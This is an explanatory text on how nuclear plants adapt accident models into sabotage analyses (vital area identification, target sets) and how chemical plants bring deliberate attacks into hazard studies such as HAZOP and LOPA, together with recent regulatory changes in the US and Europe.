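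These figures concern numbers of events. The share of losses caused by attacks can depend mostly on how a single event is classified. Suppose 99 of the 100 events cost £1 million each and the remaining one cost £901 million. Attacks caused 91% of the losses if that event was one of the ten attacks, but only 0.9% if it was mislabelled and was in fact an accident.

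## How nuclear plants turn an accident model into a sabotage model

Confirmed cases of sabotage at nuclear plants are too few, and sometimes too disputed, to show what a serious attack would do. Nuclear security analysts therefore start with the plant and ask what a capable adversary could do to it. The plant's accident model already contains much of the answer, because an attacker who wants to melt the reactor core has to disable the same pumps, valves and power supplies that would have to fail in an accident.

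The method is called vital area identification. A vital area is a part of a nuclear plant that the owner must protect so that sabotage cannot cause a serious release of radioactive material. The analysis lists rooms rather than equipment because locks, alarms and guards protect rooms.

### From protecting everything to protecting enough

NRC guidance of 1978 treated essentially all safety-related equipment as vital. Reactors have several back-ups for most safety functions, so there was a lot of this equipment, and guarding it all was expensive. The NRC paid the Sandia laboratory to work out which areas really needed protection.

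Varnado and Ortiz (1979), in *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification*, drew a fault tree whose basic events were acts of sabotage, replaced each act with the places where someone could carry it out, and solved the tree for combinations of places. In the plants they had analysed, millions of combinations of acts could cause a release, but the acts took place in only 20 to 40 areas per plant. In three to seven of those areas, an intruder could cause a release without going anywhere else. The other areas mattered only in combination. By 1980 analysts had applied the method to about 30 plants (Varnado and Haarman, *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, 1980), and they later applied it to every plant in the United States.

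An NRC committee set up in 1985 wanted plants to protect enough equipment to prevent a release, rather than everything related to safety. The NRC's *Vital equipment/area guidelines study* (1988) recommended protecting the vessel and pipes that hold the reactor's cooling water, plus one complete set of the equipment needed to shut down the reactor and keep it stable. The NRC did not formally adopt this approach at the time. In 1999 the commissioners asked for a plan to change the rules along similar lines by 2002, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 interrupted this work. The NRC then ordered plants to strengthen their defences, reviewed its whole security programme and issued a rewritten regulation in 2009.

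While that work was under way, Varnado and Whitehead updated the method in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees* (2008). Williams, Clark and colleagues still treat it as the de facto standard in *Toward a New Approach for Vital Area Identification for Cutting-Edge Nuclear Facilities* (2023), although they want to change it.

### The steps of the analysis

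The analyst first lists every store of radioactive material on the site. At a power reactor, the main ones are the core and the spent fuel pool. For a smaller store, she assumes that an attack turns all the material into particles fine enough to inhale, and she drops the store from the analysis if that release would stay within the regulatory limit. She then asks whether an adversary could scatter the material directly or would have to rely on the heat and pressure already in the plant to do it. The massive structures around a core make direct scattering unlikely there.

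Next she lists the initiating events that an adversary could cause. Most come from the PRA, because a person can deliberately cause any initiating event that can happen by chance. But Varnado and Whitehead warn that the PRA's list will have gaps. Safety analysts leave out some events as too improbable, and a PRA that covers only the core leaves out the fuel pool.

The PRA also shows which safeguards should respond to each initiating event, what power and cooling water they depend on, and how much equipment is enough, such as one pump out of three. If no safeguard could cope with an event, the analyst enters that event in the tree as sufficient by itself.

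The analyst can now build the sabotage fault tree, with a release caused by sabotage as its top event. An OR gate joins the stores of radioactive material, since an adversary needs to cause a release from only one. Each path through an accident event tree that ends in core damage becomes an AND gate, which joins the initiating event to the loss of the safeguards that failed along that path. The sabotage tree has less detail than the PRA about how equipment fails. The PRA distinguishes a pump that fails to start from one that starts and then stops, but the sabotage tree treats both as a disabled pump. The sabotage tree needs more detail about location, because it has to show every place from which someone could disable the pump, including remote ones.

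The analyst now checks whether an adversary could carry out each act by comparing it with the design basis threat. This is the adversary that a plant must be able to defeat, described by number of attackers, equipment, skill and inside help. She deletes any act beyond that adversary's means. Varnado and Whitehead leave this step until late so that the tree remains usable when the design basis threat changes. If the adversary can carry out an act from outside the site, locking rooms will not prevent it, so the analyst marks it as certain to happen.

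Sandia's *An Introduction to Vital Area Identification* (2005), a training course, uses two descriptions of the adversary. The first covers what he can do to equipment once he reaches it, and the second covers how well he can get past fences and guards. Only the first belongs in vital area identification. The course advises designers of a new plant to choose this description with the plant's whole life in mind, perhaps 40 years or more, because they cannot easily move rooms later. The second description typically changes every six months to two years.

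The analyst then replaces each remaining act with the areas where someone could carry it out, and a computer program finds the tree's minimal cut sets. Each is a target set, a combination of areas where an adversary could cause a release, but only by reaching all of them. The program keeps every target set, no matter how unlikely the same failures would be in an accident.

A plant can block a target set by protecting any one of the areas in it. To find the combinations that block all of the target sets, the program changes every OR gate to AND and every AND gate to OR, and replaces "the adversary enters this area" with "the adversary cannot enter this area". The minimal solutions are the candidate sets of vital areas. Protecting any one candidate set is enough, so the owner can choose among them by cost, effect on safety, and the reliability of the equipment inside.

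### What happens to the probabilities

The sabotage tree looks like the accident tree it came from, but the analyst has to treat several kinds of event differently.

| | In the accident model | In the sabotage model |
|---|---|---|
| Very rare failures | Drop out as negligible | Return if an adversary could cause them |
| Rescue by an operator | Fails with an estimated probability | Always happens or never happens |
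| Power from outside the plant | Fails at an estimated rate | Fails during the attack |
| Random equipment failures | May coincide with other failures | Do not coincide with the attack |
| Maintenance outages and human errors | Have their own probabilities | Drop out |
| Result | A frequency of damage | Sets of areas |

Varnado and Whitehead use the PRA's logic but not its probabilities, because those assume that nobody is interfering with the equipment. Regulators also do not assign a frequency to the attack itself, because they doubt that anyone can estimate one.

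The analyst counts on an operator to rescue the plant only if six conditions hold. The operator must have enough time, be able to reach the equipment, and be safe from interference by the adversary. The equipment must be ready for use, there must be an approved procedure, and the staff must have practised it in similar conditions. The analyst assumes that the operator always succeeds if all six conditions hold and never succeeds otherwise. THERP would give a probability between these extremes.

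Assuming that the plant loses outside power at the worst moment is pessimistic, but leaving out random failures is optimistic. Leaving them out is reasonable for hidden faults, since an adversary who doesn't know about a fault cannot time his attack to coincide with it. It is less reasonable for planned maintenance, because an insider can read the schedule. Varnado and Whitehead deal with maintenance separately, noting that when vital equipment is out of service, the plant may have to protect the area that holds its back-up.

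### The cooling plant, converted

Suppose the invented cooling plant has both pumps in room 1, the reserve valve in room 2 and the thick pipe in room 3. Normal cooling runs on outside power, and each pump has its own engine beside it. The adversary in the design basis threat can break the pipe.

The accident logic is:

overheating = (normal cooling stops AND pump A fails AND pump B fails AND valve stays shut) OR pipe breaks

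Since the plant loses outside power, normal cooling is certain to stop, and that event drops out of the expression. The adversary can disable either pump from room 1. The operator's rescue meets all six conditions, so the valve stays shut only if the adversary reaches room 2. Replacing events with rooms gives:

overheating = (room 1 AND room 1 AND room 2) OR room 3

Entering room 1 twice is the same as entering it once, so the target sets are rooms 1 and 2 together, and room 3 alone. Swapping the gates gives the rooms to protect:

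protection = (room 1 OR room 2) AND room 3

The plant must therefore protect room 3 and either of the others. The NRC's committee made a similar recommendation in the 1980s, to protect the pipes that hold the cooling water and one working set of safety equipment.

The second pump no longer affects the calculation, because it adds no protection against an intruder in room 1. A third pump in the same room wouldn't help either. Moving pump B to its own room would force the intruder to visit three rooms instead of two, unless he attacked the pipe.

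The answer also depends heavily on the yes-or-no assumptions. If the plant had no approved procedure for opening the valve, the analyst would assume the operator never opens it. Room 1 would then be a target set by itself, and the plant would have to protect rooms 1 and 3. The same would be true while the valve was taken apart for repair. In the accident model, by contrast, a slightly higher probability of operator error raises the frequency of overheating only slightly.

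The method treats the two candidate sets as equally good, but they differ in how likely the remaining safeguard is to fail by accident. Suppose the plant protects rooms 2 and 3, and an intruder wrecks the pumps in room 1. The vessel now depends on the operator, who fails to open the valve one time in ten. If the plant protects rooms 1 and 3 instead, and the intruder wrecks the valve, the vessel depends on the pumps. Both pumps fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011, or about once in 900 times. An intruder who is kept out of the vital areas is about 90 times as likely to succeed by luck under the first arrangement. Varnado and Whitehead suggest that owners prefer a set with more reliable equipment, but they offer this as one consideration among several.

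### The pipe and relative weight

The plant and the logic that connects its parts are unchanged, but the pipe, which the accident analyst dropped as negligible, is now the only single-room target and appears in every set of rooms worth protecting.

An analyst who started from the shortened accident list would have locked room 1 or room 2 and left room 3 open. Anyone who reuses an accident model to study attacks should therefore start from the full list of scenarios, including those the accident analyst screened out.

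The reversal leaves open whether attacks or accidents matter more at this plant. The accident model gives a frequency of 11 overheatings in a million years, but the sabotage model gives only a list of rooms, which nobody can add to a frequency. Attacks on the pipe could cause far more expected loss than all the accidents or far less, depending on how often people try and how often they succeed.

Even the pipe's rank among the attack scenarios depends partly on a decision about whom to defend against. If the adversary in the design basis threat lacked the means to break the pipe, analysts would leave out room 3, and protecting either of the other rooms would be enough. The pipe would go from ranking first to being excluded because an official description changed, with no new evidence about how likely an attack is. Accident models also have cut-offs, but analysts can at least estimate how much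 risk lies below them.

In practice, the design basis threat largely determines how much effort goes into security. The plant spends what it needs to defeat that adversary, and vital area identification helps keep the cost down. Nobody has compared the benefit of spending an extra pound on guards with that of spending it on pumps. Sandt and Williams (2022), in *Technique for Managing STPA Results in Physical Security Applications*, point out that security has no equivalent of the one-in-a-million threshold used in safety work. Every scenario within the design basis threat stays relevant, however improbable.

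### Testing the protection

Once the owner has chosen the vital areas, security engineers design protection that must detect intruders, delay them and bring armed guards to stop them. The timing of these steps matters as much as the strength of each one.

Delaying an intruder helps only after somebody has noticed him. Suppose an alarm sounds when he crosses the fence of the invented plant. He then needs eight minutes to reach the pipe and break it, and the guards need five to get there, so they arrive in time. If the only working alarm were on the last door, he might need just two more minutes after it sounded, and the guards would arrive three minutes late, even though neither they nor the walls had changed.

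Engineers often summarise the result as the probability that the guards arrive in time multiplied by the probability that they then win. With invented values of 0.9 and 0.8, the defence succeeds 72% of the time. This figure applies only if an attack takes place. Engineers can use it to compare designs against the same adversary, but not to estimate how often attacks will happen.

Plants also run force-on-force exercises, in which a team stages a mock attack against the plant's guards. Planners use target sets to help choose what the team should try to reach. The exercises can reveal mistakes that no fault tree would contain, such as guards misunderstanding an order, but plants run too few of them to estimate the guards' success rate precisely. A guard force that would lose one attack in four still has about a 6% chance of winning ten exercises in a row. The results are also weaker evidence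 if the guards know an exercise is coming, or if the attacking team keeps using the same methods.

Pump tests have some of the same limits, but a plant can test a pump hundreds of times, and being observed does not improve the pump's performance. The causes of pump failure also do not change in response to test results, whereas a real adversary might study the results and look for a way around them.

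### When a lock makes an accident worse

A locked door that delays an intruder may also delay an operator in an emergency. Varnado and Whitehead note that a plant could drop its access controls when an emergency begins, but an adversary who caused the emergency would then find the remaining doors open. They suggest that owners should prefer vital areas where locks will not hinder operators.

Suppose the owner of the invented plant protects room 2 with a new lock, which doubles the chance that the operator fails to open the valve in time, from 0.1 to 0.2. The expected number of overheatings by accident then doubles from 11 to 22 in a million years. The owner can calculate this increase, but she can't calculate how many overheatings by sabotage the lock would prevent over the same period, because she doesn't know how often anyone will try to get into room 2.

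The owner can protect rooms 1 and 3 instead, which also blocks every target set. The pumps in room 1 start automatically, so nobody has to run to them in an emergency, and those rooms also have the more reliable equipment. She therefore doesn't have to decide whether the lock is worth it. A plant can sometimes avoid a conflict between safety and security by choosing a different set of areas, so it makes sense to look at all the candidates before buying locks. But if the valve had been the only back-up, she would have had to weigh accidents against attacks without a common scale.

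Workers may need to leave a vital area quickly as well as enter it. Having fewer doors makes the area easier to guard but can leave people with a longer way out through smoke or steam. Hardware such as doors that open from inside with a push helps. Gunfire is harder to deal with, since a guard who shoots at an intruder may hit a colleague, a steam pipe or the equipment he is defending.

Safety measures can also conflict with each other. In an example from Sandia's course, a building contains hazardous material that might leak. More emergency exits help the workers escape, but each exit is another place where the material can get out. The specialists have to use their judgement to balance these two risks, even though neither involves an adversary.

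### What the accident model leaves out

A sabotage tree built from a PRA has the same omissions as the PRA. Putting back the rare events that safety analysts screened out does not add the events they never considered. Williams and colleagues argue that analysts too often treat the PRA's initiating events as a full list of what an adversary could start. Equipment outside the buildings that the safety analysis covers may be able to cause the same upset, and if nobody puts it in the tree, analysts will not find it in any later step.

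They also object to treating all core damage as equally bad. This simplifies the tree but leaves out equipment that would limit a release after the core is damaged. It fits some new reactor designs especially badly, because they depend less on pumps and more on passive features, such as heat flowing away through a wall. PRA was developed mainly for active equipment such as pumps, and analysts have not agreed on how to include passive features.

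Their main proposal is a master logic diagram, which starts from the release of material and works down through the functions that prevent it, whether a pump or a wall performs them. They also propose grading scenarios by how bad the consequences are, instead of deleting those beyond the design basis threat, the official description of the adversary. Designers of a new reactor may not have access to that description, and grading by consequence lets them start without it. However, the resulting list is longer and doesn't show which scenarios an adversary could carry out.

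Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is another way to look for missing scenarios. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system, even if every part works. The analyst lists the control actions that keep the system safe, and considers four ways in which each could go wrong:

- nobody gives the command when it is needed;
- somebody gives it when it is not needed;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
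- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

In the invented plant, one control action is the operator's command to open the reserve valve. He may fail to give it because the control-room display shows the pumps running when they have stopped. A faulty sensor, a wiring mistake or deliberate tampering with the signal could cause this. With STPA, analysts identify the dangerous situation first, without assuming a cause, so the method suits a problem that includes both accidents and attacks.

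It may also change the target sets. Suppose someone in the control room could stop both pumps and make the display show them running. The operator would then leave the valve shut, so the control room, which was not on the original map of three rooms, would be a target set by itself. A careful analyst might have found this from the PRA, but only if she had asked what the operator relies on.

The drawback of STPA is that it produces a very large number of scenarios without ranking them by importance. Sandt and Williams propose building a fault tree for each unsafe control action, converting its events to areas, and ranking the areas by how often they appear. They demonstrate the method on a hypothetical research reactor, without probabilities or a complete PRA. The method makes a long list easy to sort, but frequency is a poor substitute for importance. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 of the invented cooling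 plant each appear in exactly one target set, so a count ranks them equally, even though an adversary in room 3 can cause overheating without entering another room. Sandt and Williams suggest that later versions could combine the count with a measure of consequences, but the three rooms would still rank equally because every target set in that plant leads to the same overheating.

Rahayu, Purba and Stepanov (2025), in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Dynamic Risk Assessment of Blended Threats*, restore probabilities to the analysis. They use STPA to find dangerous control actions at a plant with digital controls, then simulate the worst scenarios minute by minute. They apply the method to a combined physical and computer attack on a model research reactor, in which false sensor data could lead operators to do the wrong thing. The simulation estimates how much time the operators lose and how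 much more likely a bad outcome becomes. This is more realistic than assuming that a rescue always or never happens, but the results are still conditional on the attack occurring.

So far, the evidence for these additions comes from hypothetical plants and model reactors. A stronger test would have two teams analyze the same real plant, one with STPA and one without, and compare the areas they found.

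### The rules in 2026

In 2024, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues guidance to governments on nuclear security, replaced its *Identification of Vital Areas at Nuclear Facilities* (2013) with *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas*. The new guide still covers vital areas, but adds guidance on identifying and categorising possible sabotage targets more generally.

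The United States may make larger changes. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its reactor security rules and make them responsive to "credible risks". *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule the NRC proposed in June 2026, would replace many detailed requirements with general performance standards. It was still a proposal in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order.

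The proposal would introduce the term "achievable target set" for a target set that meets two conditions. The adversary in the design basis threat must be capable of causing its loss, and that loss must lead irreversibly to a release above a stated dose, with no chance for the plant's staff to prevent the release after the adversary can no longer interfere. A plant that could show it had no such sets, without relying on guards, alarms or operators, would be exempt from most of the main physical protection regulation. This would reward designers for making sabotage harmless instead of merely difficult. But safety would also depend heavily on a complete analysis, since missing one achievable target set could remove most of a plant's required protection.

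The proposal would also give plants with achievable target sets more freedom. The current regulation requires at least ten armed responders, but under the proposal each plant could determine its own minimum. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two. Each guard would be required to join a force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year, though the plant would still hold at least one full exercise annually. A general duty to manage conflicts between safety and security would replace the separate rule on them.

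The proposal would also replace "high assurance" in the security rules with "reasonable assurance", the phrase used in safety. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two mean the same in practice and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality. The same wording would then cover accidents and attacks, although security analysts have no estimated frequency of attacks to compare with it, as safety analysts do for accidents.

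The NRC (2026) said the proposal would focus on credible risks without weakening security. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argued in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the rule would make attacks leading to meltdowns more likely to succeed and that its purpose was to save reactor owners money. The NRC estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Its summary of that estimate does not quantify any change in sabotage risk.

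## How chemical plants bring attacks into hazard analysis

Nuclear regulators specify the attackers that plant owners must guard against, but most owners of chemical plants have to decide this for themselves. The United States has fewer than 60 sites with working power reactors, but in 2023 it had about 3,300 high-risk chemical facilities, according to an official notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023). These ranged from refineries to fertiliser warehouses. Few have a full PRA that an analyst could convert into a sabotage tree, and a company that sells solvents on thin margins will be reluctant to pay for one. The industry therefore relies mainly on ratings by teams of experts and on the hazard studies that plants already carry out for accidents.

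### Rating assets and adversaries

After the attacks of September 2001, American engineering and trade bodies published several versions of a procedure called security vulnerability assessment. The American Petroleum Institute (API) and the refiners' association NPRA adapted one of them for their members as the *Security Vulnerability Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries* (2003). Moore's *API Standard 780 Security Risk Assessment Methodology* describes how this methodology became a formal standard, API 780, first published in 2013. The second edition, *Security Risk Assessment Methodology for the Petroleum and Petrochemical Industries*, came out in May 2026 and covers problems from theft to insider sabotage and terrorism.

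In the 2003 version, a core team of three to five people, who together know the plant's processes and its security, works through five steps. They first list the site's assets, such as tanks, control rooms and data, and assess what each one does, what already protects it and how bad its loss would be. Next, they consider who might attack, from terrorists to disgruntled employees, and how attractive each asset would be to each attacker. Third, they judge how easily each attacker could get past the existing protection, and write scenarios for the most important targets. They then use these judgements to rank the risks. Finally, they propose countermeasures and rate the risks again to see how much the countermeasures would help.

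Each rating runs from 1 to 5:

| | Lowest rating (1) | Highest rating (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | No credible evidence that anyone is able or means to attack | A capable adversary means to attack, and attacks on similar assets recur often |
| Attractiveness | The adversary has no interest in the asset | The adversary has a very high interest in it |
| Vulnerability | Several effective layers of protection | No effective protection |
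| Consequence | Possible minor injury on site | Possible deaths off site |

The team drops an asset from the detailed analysis if its consequence rating is only 1 or 2, and leaves it to the site's general protection. It also drops adversaries with threat ratings that low. An accident analyst can screen out rare scenarios, but this team can't because it has no frequencies to use.

The team can start its consequence ratings from the plant's accident study, but it can't simply copy the study's results. The worst case in an American accident study is usually a release from the largest single vessel, because two vessels seldom burst on the same day by chance. An attacker might damage several at once. API and NPRA therefore warn that a deliberate release may be larger than the worst case in the accident study.

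After discussing threat, attractiveness and vulnerability, the team settles on one rating for likelihood. It then combines likelihood with consequence on a grid of 25 squares. Six squares count as high risk, nine as medium and ten as low.

### What a score can support

API and NPRA describe the whole procedure as qualitative. The ratings are ordinal, which means that a higher number indicates more, but not how much more. People tend to do arithmetic with such ratings even though nobody has established that the step from 2 to 3 is the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

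In an invented example, a team rates a tank of toxic gas and a solvent store. The gas tank is very attractive to attackers but very well protected.

| | Threat | Attractiveness | Vulnerability | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas tank | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Solvent store | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.7 | 18 |

An attack on the gas tank ranks as more likely if the team averages the ratings, but an attack on the solvent store does if it multiplies them. Multiplying looks more principled because analysts multiply probabilities, yet its result depends on how the team numbers its five grades. Without changing its opinion of either asset, the team could just as well have numbered them 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order. The products would be 4 × 16 × 1 = 64 for the gas tank and 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 for the solvent store, so the gas tank would rank first again.

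Some conclusions don't depend on the numbering. If the gas tank rated at least as high as the solvent store in every column, and higher in one, any sensible rule would rank it first. A company can also use ratings to identify which of its sites deserve a closer look, but not to conclude that one risk is twice another or that a new fence has halved a risk.

The grid also puts very different events in the same class. An event with the highest consequence rating and the lowest likelihood, which might kill people in the next street, counts as medium. So does an event with the lowest consequence rating and the highest likelihood, which might cause a cut hand.

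The ratings also overlap. API and NPRA acknowledge that attractiveness already includes the consequences of an attack and the difficulty of carrying it out, which the team also rates separately. A tank near a town scores highly for consequence and, for the same reason, for attractiveness. This is partly justified, because an attacker who wants casualties is more likely to choose that tank. But the overlap gives consequence more influence on the ranking than the grid suggests, by an amount nobody has specified.

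These problems become serious when a company compares attacks with accidents. Many companies use a similar grid for accidents, in which each likelihood row usually stands for a range of frequencies, such as once in 10 to 100 years. Engineers can check at least some of those frequencies against plant records, but a likelihood rating of 3 in a security assessment doesn't correspond to any frequency. If a company puts attacks and accidents on one grid, someone has to match the security ratings to the frequency rows, and that choice determines how much weight attacks get relative to accidents. Where the rows are a factor of ten apart, moving every attack up one row multiplies the expected loss from attacks by ten, with no new evidence.

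### Why attackers prefer some plants

API and NPRA use attractiveness as a substitute for the likelihood of an attack. The factors they list as possible attractions for a terrorist include the casualties and economic damage an attack could cause, the company's fame, a nearby landmark and easy access. They say attractiveness is arguably the dominant factor in terrorist risk. They also say that this risk is hard to assess because attacks are rare and there are many possible targets, which they call a major dilemma.

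If attackers seriously damaged one of 3,300 sites every ten years, a given site would be hit on average once every 33,000 years, so almost no team can learn about attacks from its own site's history. API and NPRA concede that the available threat information is vague for most facilities. They suggest assuming that international terrorism is possible at any site that is attractive enough as a target, then adjusting for whatever is known locally. The estimated likelihood of attack therefore depends mainly on the plant's own features, with very little evidence about who might attack it.

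More recent methods consider attackers' goals more closely. In *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system*, Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021) give each harmful event four severity scores, for economic loss, reputation, the environment and human life, and match the pattern of scores to different attackers' goals. A non-violent activist might want to stop production but would avoid an event that could kill someone, whereas a terrorist might seek it out. With a single severity rating, analysts would rank that event first for both attackers.

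Attackers can also switch targets in response to defenses. *Identification of reference scenarios for security attacks to the process industry* (Iaiani, Tugnoli and Cozzani, 2022) reviews several models based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. In these models, the defender chooses what to protect and the attackers adapt. Suppose a company owns two similar depots and doubles the guards at one. The other depot is now the easier target, so its attractiveness should rise even though nothing there has changed. A team that rates one site at a time will miss this and overestimate how much safer the company has become.

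### Adding deliberate causes to a HAZOP

A HAZOP, the accident team's table of deviations, causes and safeguards, already contains much of the information about how an attack would turn into a release, which a ranking of assets does not show. For each deviation, security reviewers also ask whether somebody could cause it on purpose and, if so, whether each safeguard would still work.

In a hypothetical vessel, pressure rises if the outlet valve closes. An alarm alerts the operator, an automatic system can shut off the feed, and a spring-loaded relief valve opens if the pressure gets too high.

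| Entry in the study | Accident | Intruder in the control network |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet valve closes | A faulty controller closes it | The intruder closes it |
| Alarm and operator | The operator usually responds | The alarm may not sound |
| Automatic shutdown | Usually works | Works only if the intruder can't reach it |
| Relief valve | Usually opens | Usually opens, because no computer controls it |

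Engineers call a systematic version of this a security process hazard analysis (PHA) review. They look for scenarios in which an intruder could use the network to produce the cause and disable every safeguard. If such a scenario would have serious consequences, they can add a safeguard that isn't connected to the network or require stronger protection for the network. The scenario in the example doesn't qualify, because an intruder can't disable the relief valve through the network.

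The review is quick because the accident team has already done most of the analysis. Like vital area identification, it treats each safeguard as either available or lost, so the team doesn't have to estimate an intruder's skill. However, the answers apply only to an adversary who attacks through the network. Somebody with tools and a site pass might be unable to enter the network but able to reach the relief valve. To cover that person, the team has to ask the questions again using a site plan, because a HAZOP table does not normally record where equipment is or who can reach it.

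HAZOP teams also usually leave out scenarios that need two unrelated failures at the same moment, a gap that matters more for attacks than for accidents. Someone reviewing the finished table would miss these scenarios, just as the shortened accident list for the cooling plant left out the thick pipe.

Iaiani and colleagues (2022) argue that HAZOP and similar techniques have no systematic way to account for deliberate attacks. They also point out that the standard security methods, including API 780, require teams to identify scenarios but don't include a detailed procedure for doing so. Iaiani and colleagues provide reference scenarios for common types of storage as bow-tie diagrams, which they checked against more than 20 security incidents from the past 50 years.

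### Working back from the damage

The University of Bologna group has developed two methods that run a HAZOP in reverse to analyze attacks through a plant's control system. PHAROS starts from major accidents such as a release of hazardous material. POROS, which Iaiani and colleagues set out in 2021, also covers lost production and damaged equipment. Analysts use both to look for combinations that an ordinary HAZOP might leave out.

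A process plant usually has a basic computer control system that runs the process from minute to minute, and a computerized safety instrumented system that shuts equipment down when a measurement goes beyond a safe limit. The two should be separate. A POROS team divides the plant into sections and lists the components that either system can operate. It then lists the harmful events possible in each section, scores their severity and keeps the serious ones. For each serious event, the team works out what would have to happen physically to cause it, which combinations of components could make that happen, and which safeguards would still prevent it.

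POROS analysts assume that the intruder has already defeated all the network's defences and can give any instruction, so their results apply only to a very successful break-in.

Iaiani and colleagues applied the method to an offshore gas compression platform that normally has nobody on board. A six-hour forced shutdown would cost about $355,000 in lost production, which put it at the second of four severity levels. Damage to major equipment could stop production for two to four weeks, and four weeks at the same rate would cost nearly $40 million before repairs. No event scored above the lowest level for harm to people, because the platform was empty. The same analysis of a crowded refinery might produce a quite different list of serious events.

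The team found 12 combinations of manipulated components that mattered for the serious events, and seven of them involved a single component. The count covers only the manipulations that would start an event. Automatic shutdowns, alarms or both also protected against every combination, and an intruder would normally have to disable these too.

For that reason the safety system was the most critical part of the network. An intruder has to stop it from responding, and some of the 12 combinations used only components that it controls. Accident analysts count the safety system only as protection, but an intruder who gets into it can also use it to cause damage.

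An intruder cannot operate physical safeguards such as relief valves through the network, but these safeguards only work against certain kinds of harm. Iaiani and colleagues found no physical safeguard that would help for nine of the 12 combinations. Engineers also size relief valves for particular accidents, and the team wants them to consider deliberate manipulation as well, because it could produce a greater flow than the valve can handle.

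The paper presents alarms, indicator lights and manual switches as more promising safeguards. The platform had many of these, and the paper suggests that an intruder would need detailed, up-to-date knowledge to disable them all, probably with help from an insider. That is plausible, but it depends on how the devices are connected. If twenty alarms all report through one computer, an intruder may only need to disable that computer.

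An accident analysis can understate the threat from an attack by leaving out rare combinations, but it can also exaggerate it. Some dangerous states in the accident study can't be produced through the control system, so copying the accident worst case would overstate the threat. Iaiani and colleagues caution against generalising from one platform, but this mismatch should arise at any plant where some equipment isn't connected to the network.

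### When one intruder disables several safeguards

After a HAZOP, chemical engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a scenario has enough safeguards. LOPA is a simplified event tree that follows one cause to one consequence and counts only independent safeguards. If the resulting frequency of the consequence is above the company's target, the plant needs another safeguard or a better one.

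Suppose the outlet valve on the invented vessel closes by mistake once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in 10, and the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. The vessel then bursts with a frequency of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000 per year

The rules of layer of protection analysis (LOPA) keep analysts from double-counting safeguards that obviously depend on each other. If the alarm and the shutdown rely on the same pressure sensor, for instance, the analyst may count only one of them. This works well for faults, which spread through shared parts. But an intruder can also make safeguards that share no process equipment fail together, through a common network, a contractor's laptop or a trusted employee.

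The table gives the chance that the vessel bursts once the outlet valve has closed:

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of bursting |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Intruder has disabled the alarm and the shutdown | 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| The same, and the relief valve is too small for the flow | none needed | Certain |

An analyst who used the accident figure for the intruder would be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in the second case and 100,000 in the third, even if every individual failure probability were correct.

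In 2017, intruders got into the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Iaiani and colleagues, the intruders were trying to cause an explosion, and an error in their own code stopped them. The failure probabilities in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would not have included that error.

LOPA can still help an owner choose between safeguards. Suppose she can afford either a second automatic shutdown or a second relief valve. Each would prevent nine out of ten of the accidents that get past the existing safeguards, reducing the accident frequency to 1 in 10 million per year. But an intruder who can disable one automatic shutdown can probably disable two, so the extra shutdown leaves his chance of success at 1 in 100, while the extra relief valve lowers it to 1 in 1,000. If the two cost the same, she should buy the valve however likely an attack is. If the valve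 costs five times as much, the choice depends on how likely an attack is, and a threat rating of "medium" is too imprecise to decide it.

Engineers can also restore independence by separating the computer systems. Under the international standards for industrial cybersecurity, ISA/IEC 62443, they divide a control network into separately protected zones, so that an intruder has to break into several. Iaiani and colleagues warn that barriers between systems that must work together can also make those systems less reliable, and leave the cost-benefit analysis to future research. For example, a shutdown signal may not get through if a barrier it has to cross fails.

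### What the law requires

American law used to require high-risk chemical sites to plan for attacks. The Department of Homeland Security established the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007, which required companies to report their holdings of listed chemicals. The department decided which sites were high-risk, and those sites had to carry out approved security plans. Congress had to renew the programme periodically. *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) records that the House of Representatives voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but a motion to take up the bill was blocked in the Senate. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023.

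The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, lost its power to inspect sites or enforce their plans. In *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, CISA encourages companies to keep their security measures and offers voluntary help through its ChemLock service.

The programme had not returned by September 2026, when the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Chemical Security*. High-risk sites now manage their own security risks. The companies and officials GAO interviewed considered the loss of staff vetting the most serious result. CFATS had required sites to check employees against the government's terrorist watchlist, which companies can't search themselves. In May 2026 CISA was still exploring whether it could offer such checks under its other powers. Its chemical security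 staff had fallen from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025.

Other laws still impose security duties on some sites, such as those at ports, and federal accident rules still require many plants to analyse their process hazards. An American chemical company may therefore be legally required to study accidents but not attacks. This difference results from a blocked Senate vote, not from an official estimate of which matters more.

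The Seveso III Directive of 2012 is Europe's main law on major accidents. It defines a major accident as any serious release, fire or explosion that results from uncontrolled developments at a site, whatever the motive. But its list of causes that a company's safety report must cover names operational, external and natural causes and does not mention deliberate acts. Iaiani and colleagues (2022) conclude that the directive addresses security only marginally.

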